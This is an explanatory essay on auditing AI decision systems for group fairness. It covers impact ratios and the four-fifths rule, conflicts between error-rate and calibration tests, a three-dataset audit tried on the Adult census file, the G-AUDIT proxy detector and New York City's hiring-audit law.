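# Auditing AI systems with training data, reference populations and deployment data

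## What fairness metrics measure and what they leave out

A fairness audit of an AI system checks whether the system treats groups of people unequally, for example women and men, or members of different ethnic groups. Most audited systems sort people, for example by ranking job applicants, estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or picking out benefit claims for investigation. The auditor usually takes the people the model has scored, splits them by group, and compares how often the model's output was favourable, or how often it was wrong, in each group. The resulting number is an output fairness metric. Free toolkits such as Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360 compute several of these metrics from a single table of cases.

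In a 2024 workshop paper, *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders argue that output metrics can validate unfair systems because they cover only the model's own data. They propose an audit that combines this data with records of the model's use and population statistics. Two of the three work at Eticas.ai, which builds software for this kind of audit, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic behind their criticism is easy to check.

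### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest metrics compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision:

selection rate = members of the group selected ÷ members of the group scored

An auditor can compare two groups' selection rates by subtraction or by division. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. When the rates are equal, the difference is zero and the impact ratio is 1. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same system. If a bank approves 4% of one group and 2% of another, the difference is only two percentage points, while the impact ratio is 0.5.

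The impact ratio became prominent through US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024).

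The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies' official questions and answers, includes a worked example. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three figures by 60 gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the result for American Indians indicates adverse impact.

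The agencies call this a rule of thumb, and two more of their examples show why. In the first, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not infer anything from it because there were only four hires. The second shows that when nearly everyone passes, a ratio of pass rates can hide a large disparity in failure rates. Suppose nationwide figures show that a check on arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, which is above the threshold. But the check removes Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the white rate, and the agencies would treat it as having an adverse impact.

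### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. To bring that in, the auditor needs a recorded outcome for each person, usually called the target or label: whether the borrower repaid, say, or whether the new employee did the job well. With labels in hand, the auditor can compute two error-rate metrics for each group:

true positive rate = people selected whose label is positive ÷ all people whose label is positive

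false positive rate = people selected whose label is negative ÷ all people whose label is negative

A common test, equalised odds, compares groups on their true positive rate (1 minus the false negative rate) and their false positive rate. The result is the larger of the two absolute gaps, and a system passes if it is zero. Whether a higher rate harms a group depends on what selection leads to. In lending, a high false positive rate means that members of the group get loans they do not repay. In fraud detection, where selection leads to an investigation, it means that innocent members of the group come under suspicion.

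Calibration turns the question round. Instead of starting from people with a given outcome and asking what the model decided, the auditor starts from people with a given score and asks what the outcome was:

calibration: among people with score *s*, the share with a positive label is the same in every group

For a model that only outputs yes or no, there are two such shares to compare. If 70% of people given a "yes" and 20% of those given a "no" turn out positive, both figures should hold for women and for men. Otherwise the same output means different things for women and men, and whoever acts on it should interpret it differently for each group.

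### When base rates differ

Even a good model usually cannot pass all of these tests because of the base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive.

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. A perfect predictor selects exactly the qualified people. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so it passes any error-rate test, and it is also perfectly calibrated. But it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.4, half the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule.

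The obvious repairs each break something else:

| Policy | Selected from A and B | Impact ratio | True positive rates, A and B | False positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 50 and 20 | 0.4 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Add 20 unqualified people from B | 50 and 40 | 0.8 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 25% |
| Reject 25 qualified people from A | 25 and 20 | 0.8 | 50% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
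| Draw lots for 35% of the places in each group | 35 and 35 | 1.0 | 35% and 35% | 35% and 35% |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude from this kind of conflict that "every model will be deemed unfair" by one test or another. That is very nearly right. A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the rest. If two groups share the same true and false positive rates, a little algebra gives

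gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

When base rates are unequal, the left side is zero only if the model selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. The lottery in the table does this, so it avoids the conflict but is useless as a predictor.

Calibration and equal error rates conflict in the same way when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In group A it selects 40 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones, so a "yes" is right 80% of the time. In group B it selects 16 of each, so a "yes" is right half the time, and the calibration is badly off despite the equal error rates.

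This conflict became public when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The score had roughly the same overall error rate for Black and white defendants, but it falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, disputed the analysis, and much of the later argument was about whether equal error rates or equal calibration is the right test of fairness.

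The formulas don't settle that argument. They also take the base rates as given, and those rates are calculated from labels that people recorded. Perhaps 20% of group B really are qualified. Perhaps the group had worse schools, or perhaps the people who recorded the labels marked its members down. In all of these cases, the perfect predictor in the table has error rates of zero, because errors are measured against the labels.

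### The people outside the count

Suppose 100 men and 2 women apply for jobs at a company, and it hires 50 of the men and 1 of the women. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible score. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use this case to ask whether an auditor can sign off on such an employer.

Two women are too few to support any meaningful metric. Had the company hired neither, the ratio would have been 0, and had it hired both, the ratio would have been 0.5, with men as the disadvantaged group. But a larger sample would not fix the main problem. If the company had hired 5,000 of 10,000 men and 100 of 200 women, the ratio would be statistically reliable and still 1.0. If half of the men and half of the women were qualified, and the company hired exactly those, the true positive rates, false positive rates and calibration would match as well.

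The trouble is in the denominator. What matters to women in the area is their chance of ending up in one of these jobs, and that chance is a product:

share of qualified people who get hired = share who apply × share of applicants hired

Suppose the area has 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, including all the applicants in the small version of the example. Then 10% of the men applied and half of those were hired, so 5% of qualified men got the job. Among the women, 0.2% applied and half of those were hired, so 0.1% of qualified women got the job. Measured against the qualified population, the impact ratio is 0.02. The conventional metric covers only how the company treats applicants. It leaves people who never applied out of both the numerator and the denominator, so their number doesn't affect the result.

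An access barrier is anything that keeps people from applying, entering the records or being considered. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, gives the example of a job notice that asks for native English speakers. This disadvantages people of other nationalities, however fluent they are. Those who read the notice and do not apply are not counted in the employer's selection rates, so the rates do not reflect the barrier's effect on them.

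The workbook classes this as indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Direct discrimination is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Leslie and colleagues note that indirect discrimination can also carry the effects of unjust social structures and older inequalities. Structural discrimination is disadvantage that institutions and past inequality produce together, without any single biased decision. It may take the form of an access barrier, but even when a group applies in full numbers, its members can have less money, worse health records or more police contact because of how institutions treated them earlier, and the model's scores then accurately reflect those facts.

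Auditors sometimes relax the selection-rate test by comparing only people in similar circumstances, such as loan applicants with similar finances. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge the lender's own conduct. But if one group has less money because of past exclusion, the adjustment removes the disparity caused by that exclusion from the result.

### Training data, reference population and operational data

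To see past the scored group, an auditor needs data from elsewhere. There are three sources, and they differ in what they hold.

The training data are the past cases the developer used to build the model. They normally include the label and the features the model uses, and often the protected attributes. An auditor can use them to check whose history the model learned from and whether the label itself favours one group. The auditor can also search them for proxies, variables that stand in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A model without a field for sex can still sort people by sex if the other fields reveal it.

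The reference population is the set of people the system could or should reach, as described by outside data such as a census. Even if these data contain only the protected attributes, such as counts of women and men in the region, they are enough to check who is missing. A mismatch between the reference population and the people in the training data is called sample bias.

Operational data are the records of the system in use: whom it scored, what it decided and, where anyone has followed up, what happened next. With these an auditor can check whether the people the system now scores resemble those in its training data, and whether staff follow its advice. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that organisations seldom record protected attributes during operation, when the true outcome is also usually unknown. The error metrics in AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas require both, so in practice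 auditors run them on old training cases rather than on current decisions.

Operational data also matter because a person or an office usually acts on a model's output. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues separate harms at the level of the model, the system around it, and society. Speech recognition makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is a disparity in the model. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors can enter the official record and affect a ruling. An error rate from a test set measures the disparity in the model, but measuring the harm in court requires tracking how the transcripts are used there.

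A fictional case from Galdon Clavell and colleagues shows how the sources work together and what their limits are. A company is known for not hiring women, so only very strong women apply. The company knows its reputation and accepts women and men at equal rates. Because the women are the stronger pool, equal rates mean that each woman has to meet a higher standard. The company then trains a model on its past decisions. The model learns the higher standard through proxies for sex and continues to select women and men at equal rates.

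An output audit of this model finds no gap in selection rates. Error rates don't help much either, because the labels are the company's own past decisions, and a model that copies them makes few errors. Comparison with the reference population shows a shortage of women in the training data, and a search for proxies shows that the model could be treating them differently. Both findings are good reasons to investigate further, but neither proves that the company held women to a higher standard. The auditor would also need to know how the people the company hired performed afterwards, and whether the women did better than the men hired with them.

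A population comparison can mislead if the population is badly chosen. Whether 2 women among 102 applicants is surprisingly low or roughly what one would expect depends on how many women in the area have the training for the job. Comparing the applicants with all adults, all workers or all qualified workers can lead to three different conclusions. Even the right comparison shows only that people are missing from the applicant pool, not why they didn't apply. They may have expected rejection, never heard of the vacancy, or preferred other work.

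### The case for output metrics

Despite these limitations, there are decent reasons why selection rates remain the standard tool. An employer with ordinary records can calculate an impact ratio in an afternoon, because it requires only two counts per group and simple division. Auditors can calculate it the same way for a written test, an interview or a machine-learning model, and compare the results. The EEOC defends the four-fifths rule on similar practical grounds. It says that with few hires, even a large real difference will often fail a test of statistical significance, so the agencies preferred a simple measure of the difference's size.

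Selection rates also don't require a trustworthy outcome label, because they depend only on who was in the pool and who was selected. This matters because any fault in the recorded outcomes affects error rates and calibration. An employer, for example, learns how well the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can only guess how many good applicants it wrongly turned away.

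United States law has favoured narrow comparisons. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, recounts the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in Wards Cove. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed to the high share of nonwhite staff in the cannery jobs and the low share in the better ones. The Court held that these figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance, because an imbalance can have many innocent causes and an employer answerable for all of them might resort to quotas. A selection rate at one stage of hiring comes much closer to isolating a practice than a comparison with the population does. The 50% rate in the example above is evidence about how the company chooses among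 applicants, but not about why it had only two women to choose from.

The EEOC text of the four-fifths rule allows for that gap. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the employer's own actions disproportionately discouraged applicants on grounds of race, sex or ethnic group. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of women or minority candidates unusual. Where an employer kept no figures, agencies may infer adverse impact if it employs few members of a group compared with the relevant labour market, so the rule already includes a reference population as a fallback.

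The future of the official threshold is uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they contemplate liability for unequal effects whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards deciding by race. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) dated the planned rescission of their interpretive parts to November, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was already with the White House for review. Rescission would not change the statute, which requires a claimant to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer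 refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. Claimants will need selection rates to show disparate impact even if the official threshold is withdrawn.

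## A three-dataset audit tested on US census income data

Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose an audit that keeps the selection rates and error rates of a conventional audit and adds comparisons between the training data, the operational data and a reference population. The auditor calculates a set of statistics from these, groups them into warnings, and interprets the warnings together. The researchers test the method on Adult, a dataset of US survey records from 1994 used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

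### What each dataset holds

A record in the training data has four parts: the features the model uses (X), the protected attributes (S), the true label (Y) and the model's decision (D). Models tend to do well on cases they were trained on, so each decision should come from a model that was not trained on that person's record. Auditors usually do this with cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, the auditor divides the records into ten parts, trains a model on nine, uses it to decide the cases in the tenth, and repeats this until every record has a decision.

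The operational data contain only X and D, and the reference data contain only S.

An auditor can compare two datasets only on variables that both contain, which limits the method more than the paper acknowledges. Training data and reference data share S, so the auditor can check whether women are missing from the training data. Training data and operational data share X and D. Operational data and reference data share no variables, yet the paper lists a comparison between them among its warnings. To make that comparison, the auditor would have to persuade the owner to start recording sex and ethnicity, or guess them from the features.

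### Probes and signals

The paper's word for a single statistic is a probe. The gap in selection rates between women and men is one, and so is the gap between the share of women in the training data and their share in the census. Probes that measure similar things together form a signal, a broader warning that something may be wrong. There are ten signals in three groups:

| Group | Signal | What the auditor checks | Data needed |
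|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent datasets | Training distribution shift | Whether the training data match the population | S in training and reference data |
| Inconsistent datasets | Operational distribution shift | Whether the people now scored match the population | S in reference data and in operational data, which lack it |
| Inconsistent datasets | Training-operation inconsistency | Whether the people now scored resemble the training cases | X in training and operational data |
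| Suspicious data | Existence of proxies | Whether the features reveal a protected attribute | X and S in training data |
| Suspicious data | Training label disparity | Whether positive labels are more common in one group | S and Y in training data |
| Suspicious data | Informative sensitive data | Whether the protected attribute helps to predict the label | X, S and Y in training data |
| Suspicious model | Poor performance | Whether the model is often wrong | Y and D in training data |
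| Suspicious model | Prediction disparity | Whether selection rates differ | S and D in training data |
| Suspicious model | Predictive error disparity | Whether error rates differ | S, Y and D in training data |
| Suspicious model | Non-calibration | Whether a decision means the same for each group | S, Y and D in training data |

Seven of the ten need nothing beyond the training data.

The comparisons with the population are ordinary statistical tests, which in a large file pick up differences too small to matter. If a file of 24,000 people is 49% women and the population is 50% women, the gap is about three standard errors, which most analysts would call statistically significant. Someone has to decide how large a gap matters, and the paper leaves the choice of thresholds to later work.

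To compare the training data with the operational data, the auditor trains a second model to predict which dataset a record came from. If the two datasets are the same size and alike, the model will be right only about half the time. Suppose a bank built its lending model on branch customers and now uses it for people who apply by phone. If the phone applicants are younger and have shorter credit histories, the second model might identify the right dataset 80% of the time. This test considers all the features together, so it can detect unusual combinations of values that look normal individually. It doesn't show whether the difference matters for fairness. Accuracy near 50% is also only partly reassuring, because the relationship between the features and the true outcome may have changed while the features stayed the same, and the operational data contain no true outcomes to check this against.

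The signals for suspicious data are most useful in combination. For example, if women have fewer positive labels than men, but adding sex to the features doesn't improve the prediction, then the other features already contain whatever information sex gives about the label. A model can therefore reproduce the gap even if sex isn't one of its inputs.

The signals for a suspicious model are the metrics of a conventional audit plus a check on overall accuracy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues go too far in calling them "meaningless" without the other signals. A large gap in selection rates is a reason to investigate regardless of what else the auditor knows, though the auditor can rarely tell from the metrics where the gap came from.

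### Two fictional recruiters

In the last step, diagnosis, the auditor looks for an explanation that fits the whole pattern of signals. There is no formula for this, so two auditors could diagnose the same results differently. The paper explains the step with two invented cases.

In one example, a recruiter is influenced by how candidates dress, and smart clothes help women more than men. Clothing isn't recorded, so a model trained on the recruiter's decisions can't use it, but if other features reveal sex, the model will use those instead. The auditor would find proxies for sex and disparities in the labels, the predictions and probably the errors. This is omitted variable bias, in which the data lack something that influenced the decisions.

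The other case is the employer from the previous section, whose reputation for rejecting women discourages all but the strongest women from applying. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, in an area where half the workforce are women, and 20% of the men and 60% of the women are excellent candidates. The company accepts 20% of each group, so it hires all 180 excellent men but only 20 of the 60 excellent women.

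The labels and predictions show no disparity. The proxies and the training distribution shift trigger the alarm. Women make up 10% of the training data but 50% of the reference population.

A comparison with population data would also flag a company that treats everyone alike in a trade where one qualified worker in ten is a woman. If the records include candidates' qualifications, the auditor could learn more by comparing similar candidates within the training data. Among excellent candidates, the company with the higher standard for women accepted every man and one woman in three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list selection rates for people in similar circumstances among the existing metrics, but don't apply them to this case. So the population data would give the auditor a reason to look more closely, and the auditor would then find the higher standard with a fairly conventional metric.

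### The census experiment

For the test on Adult, Galdon Clavell and colleagues reduced race to white and non-white, sex to "female" and "other", and education to three levels. They trained decision trees, which classify people using a series of simple questions, and used ten-fold cross-validation to get a prediction for everyone. Then they split the file in two, treating one part as training data and the other as operational data. They used the 2020 US census as the reference population.

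They compared their own method with three others. For AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas they took the measures in the toolkits' online demonstrations. The New York method is the impact ratio, which a city law prescribes for automated hiring tools. These are the main results, with the paper's verdicts:

| Measure | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360: difference in selection rates | −0.158 (bias) | −0.072 (no bias) |
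| AI Fairness 360: disparate impact | 2.85 (bias) | 1.56 (bias) |
| AI Fairness 360: difference in true positive rates | −0.052 (no bias) | −0.012 (no bias) |
| AI Fairness 360: average odds difference | 0.058 (no bias) | 0.017 (no bias) |
| Aequitas: ratio of selection rates | 0.35 (failed) | 0.64 (failed) |
| Aequitas: ratio of false positive rates | 0.33 (failed) | 0.70 (failed) |
| Aequitas: ratio of false omission rates | 0.33 (passed) | 0.56 (passed) |
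| New York: impact ratio, training data | 0.351 (bias) | 0.369 (bias) |
| New York: impact ratio, operational data | 0.365 (bias) | 0.614 (bias) |

Three of these numbers express the same ratio. The disparate impact of 2.85 is the men's selection rate divided by the women's, New York's 0.351 is the women's divided by the men's (1 ÷ 0.351 = 2.85), and Aequitas's 0.35 is New York's figure rounded. Together, this ratio and the difference of 15.8 percentage points imply that the trees predicted a high income for about 24% of men and 8.5% of women.

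For race, the AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas results also agree, since 1 ÷ 1.56 = 0.64. They imply selection rates of about 20% for white people and 13% for everyone else. New York's figure of 0.369 on the same training data does not match. The raw counts in Aequitas can be used to check which ratio is right, and they show 0.11 non-white people selected for every white person selected. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that Adult is 86% white and 14% non-white. With a rate ratio of 0.64, the count ratio should be 14 ÷ 86 × 0.64, or about 0.10, which is close to 0.11. With 0.369 it would be 0.06. The 0.369 is probably a mistake in one cell, and it doesn't change the verdict, because both values are well below 0.8.

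Some of the verdicts conflict because AI Fairness 360 subtracts one group's error rate from the other's, while Aequitas divides them. AI Fairness 360 passes the model's errors for women and men, but Aequitas fails the false positive rates. The published figures are consistent with false positive rates of about 9.5% for men and 3% for women. The gap is only about six points, but the men's rate is about three times the women's.

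One conflict has no such explanation. For sex, the table lists a ratio of 0.33 as a fail for false positives but a pass for false omissions, and no single cut-off could produce both results. The false omission rate is the share of people predicted to earn less than $50,000 who in fact earn more. A ratio of 0.33 means that this prediction is wrong three times as often for men as for women, so the model is poorly calibrated and arguably should have failed.

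The New York method also combines sex and race. Compared with white men, the impact ratios are 0.711 for non-white men, 0.358 for white women and 0.258 for non-white women. Multiplying the first two ratios gives 0.255, close to the ratio for non-white women, so the trees show almost no penalty for being both a woman and non-white beyond the two separate penalties.

All three conventional methods found a disparity for both sex and race. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that output metrics can validate an unfair system. These metrics fail in the example of the invented employer, but in this experiment they were enough to detect the disparities.

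### What the extra data added

Galdon Clavell and colleagues report three further problems that the other methods missed. They describe these in prose, mostly without giving the underlying statistics.

One finding is that men and white people are over-represented in the training data, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the reference population. Adult is 86% white, compared with about 80% of US residents in the 1990 census and about 62% in the 2020 census, so most of the gap for race comes from the difference in dates. The paper acknowledges the mismatch in years (and in one place dates its benchmark to 2022) but considers it irrelevant to the argument, although it matters for race.

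The finding about women is better supported. They make up 33% of Adult, and their share of the population has barely changed since 1994. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, the file's creators kept only people aged 17 or over who worked and had an income above $100. This explains part of the shortfall, because the file describes workers rather than all residents. But women were a little under half of American workers in 1994, so the filter for work can't explain all of it. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) also found that the women in the file were much more likely than the men to be in their early twenties, and more likely to be Black, and attributed this to sampling.

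Another reported problem is that the labels show a larger disparity than the model does. This is true of the difference between men's and women's rates, which is 19 points in the labels and 15.8 in the predictions, but not of the ratio between them. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that 12% of the women and 32% of the men in Adult earn over $50,000, a ratio of 0.375, which is slightly closer to parity than the model's 0.351. The margin is small enough to depend on how each team cleaned the file. Measuring disparity in the labels also doesn't require a new method, since the paper itself describes AI Fairness 360 as able to measure bias in datasets as well as models.

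Galdon Clavell and colleagues suggest that label bias or historical bias caused the disparity, and conclude that the training data "should be disqualified" unless someone can justify it. Whether this is right depends on how the data are used. The labels are people's reported incomes, and men did earn more than women in 1994. A lender that trained a model on them would carry that inequality into its loans, but the same data would suit an economist measuring the pay gap.

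Sex adds little to the prediction once the model has the other features, even though sex and income are correlated, so the other features must contain the same information. This isn't surprising in Adult, which has a field for each person's relationship to the household, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. The model may be using fields like this one as proxies for sex, or women may have earned less because they worked fewer hours or in other occupations, which are also among the model's features. Sex would add little in either case. The result shows that removing the field for sex won't remove the disparity, but it doesn't show that the model is discriminating by proxy.

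The experiment did not really test the operational side of the method. Both datasets came from the same file and the same set of models, so a classifier trained to tell them apart should have found few differences. The paper says that auditors should focus on a system's impact on people, but there was no impact to measure because nobody used the predictions to make decisions and no official accepted or overruled them.

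Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare their approach to medicine, where laboratory success is only a step towards clinical trials. By that comparison, the Adult experiment is laboratory work. Developers of medical AI often skip the later steps too. Lunde found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that US regulators had cleared by December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

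### The trouble with Adult

Adult is an odd dataset for testing a fairness method, but more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it by 2021, according to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). *Retiring Adult* traces the practice to a 2009 paper by Calders, who also co-developed the three-dataset method. Ding, Hardt and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset from the original survey records with exact incomes, which let them test the effect of moving the $50,000 threshold.

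In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts a low income for nearly every woman is therefore right most of the time. An ordinary model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. More often, models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the size of the disparities changed, and so did the amount of accuracy lost by correcting them.

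Filters can have a similar effect. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) compared two versions of newer census data for California that used the same $36,000 threshold but different rules about whom to include. The share of women above the threshold was 43.8% in one version and 29.4% in the other. The label disparity in such a file therefore depends partly on choices made while preparing it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* adds that people under-report income in household surveys and that about 7% of Adult's records have missing values. It advises scepticism towards broad claims about the real world that rest on such files.

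Data for a better test of the three-dataset method already existed. Ding and colleagues had released prediction tasks built from census data for every US state and each year from 2014 to 2018. An auditor could train a model on one state, treat another as the place of deployment, and take the reference population from the same year. When Ding and colleagues trained on one state and tested on another, accuracy and fairness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, with no reliable pattern. This supports checking operational data. They also found that larger datasets did not necessarily reduce disparities, so an employer or lender warned about its training data may not fix the problem by collecting more records.

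### Finding proxies in medical training data

The three-dataset paper lists proxies as a warning sign but gives no detailed procedure for ranking them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, have developed one called G-AUDIT. It examines the training data and ranks attributes by the risk that they are a source of bias, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), handled only images, while G-AUDIT also works on text and tables.

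The worry in medicine is shortcut learning, where a model relies on something that correlates with a disease in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease itself. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler, because doctors there track the growth of tumours, and the two clinics use different cameras. A model can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, and will then make mistakes on pictures patients take with their phones.

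Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, calculate two numbers for each recorded attribute, whether it describes the patient or the way someone collected the data. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known

Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or table itself. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because it helps predict the answer and the model can detect it.

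Utility can look small even when a disparity is large. In Adult, with high incomes for 12% of women and 32% of men, the uncertainty about a person's income class is about 0.82 bits. Knowing the person's sex brings it down to 0.78. The utility is therefore only about 0.04 bits, although men are more than two and a half times as likely as women to have the positive label. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust their figures for chance and for the number of categories, and they warn against comparing magnitudes between datasets.)

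A test of detectability can be misleading where the disease affects the image, because a model might guess an attribute indirectly, by first recognising the disease. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate models to guess the attribute for malignant and benign cases. They don't separate the cases where the data influences the outcome, as when a patient's condition affects the chance of death, because doing so can create a correlation that doesn't otherwise exist.

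They first applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes are the image's size and the year it was collected, which are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a model could still recover the original height. An audit limited to protected attributes would have missed these attributes.

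To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues insert an artificial marker that a model can always detect, and link it to the label as strongly as the real attribute. They train a model on these data and test it on cases where the link is reversed. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the skin images, AUC fell by about 0.2. This figure is deliberately pessimistic, since few clinics would have the exact opposite of the training pattern.

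A test on health records shows how an apparently neutral attribute can reveal a protected one. The task was to recognise stigmatising language in doctors' notes. For two of the three types of language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black, so a model that learns which department wrote a note can also learn about the patient's sex or race. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading, which can reflect how staff order tests as well as how ill the patient is.

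G-AUDIT still requires expert judgement, because a real symptom also has high utility and high detectability, and someone who knows the disease has to distinguish it from a shortcut. The tool can test only recorded attributes, so it would miss the ruler if the file had no entry for rulers. It also doesn't compare the patients with a population. Skin colour has a utility of zero in the lesion data, but it could be zero even if the file contained almost no dark-skinned patients. An auditor still needs a reference population to detect that they are missing.

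### A checklist that adds outside evidence

Most of these tests depend on data that the system's owner provides. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) goes further than the later paper on this point. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, commissioned and published the checklist, with a disclaimer that the views are the author's and not necessarily the Board's.

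The checklist covers the steps from the world to data, from data to a model's predictions, and from predictions to decisions that affect the world again. It lists biases that can enter at each step, such as selection bias and historical bias in the early steps and automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, in the last. The auditor documents the model and maps the organisation around it, then works through questions with the developers. These include whether anyone has verified that the training data represent the population the system is for, and whether anyone has examined possible proxies.

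Galdon Clavell says inspectors who lack time for all of this should at least define the protected groups, test the outputs, examine the training data and calculate fairness metrics. This list omits operational data, so an inspector could complete it without seeing any of the deployed system's decisions.

The checklist also has an optional adversarial audit, which collects evidence without relying on the system's owner. Auditors can interview the people affected, gather records from users, scrape a public website or create fake profiles to see how the system responds. Galdon Clavell recommends this for high-risk systems once they are running, to catch proxies that appear only in real use and to check whether the owner told the auditor the truth. It would also suit the invented employer, since auditors could ask women in the area why they hadn't applied.

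## New York City's hiring audits compared with the workforce

Operational data seldom include sex or ethnicity, but New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes some of this information public for hiring software. Under the law, employers publish how many applicants of each sex and race a tool assessed, and anyone can compare those counts with a census.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has been audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the company or the result.

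Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that if the tool picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In both cases the auditor turns the rates into impact ratios for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.

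Comparing how many applicants score above the median can fail to reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but men have all 20 of the highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

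Auditors can use an employer's own records or pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few real cases, they can use test data. Pooling can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, and US guidelines judge adverse impact job by job, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Test data can be even less informative. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results could not show how the tool treats real people.

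Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city adopted this exception because ratios for very small groups are unreliable.

### Compliance and enforcement

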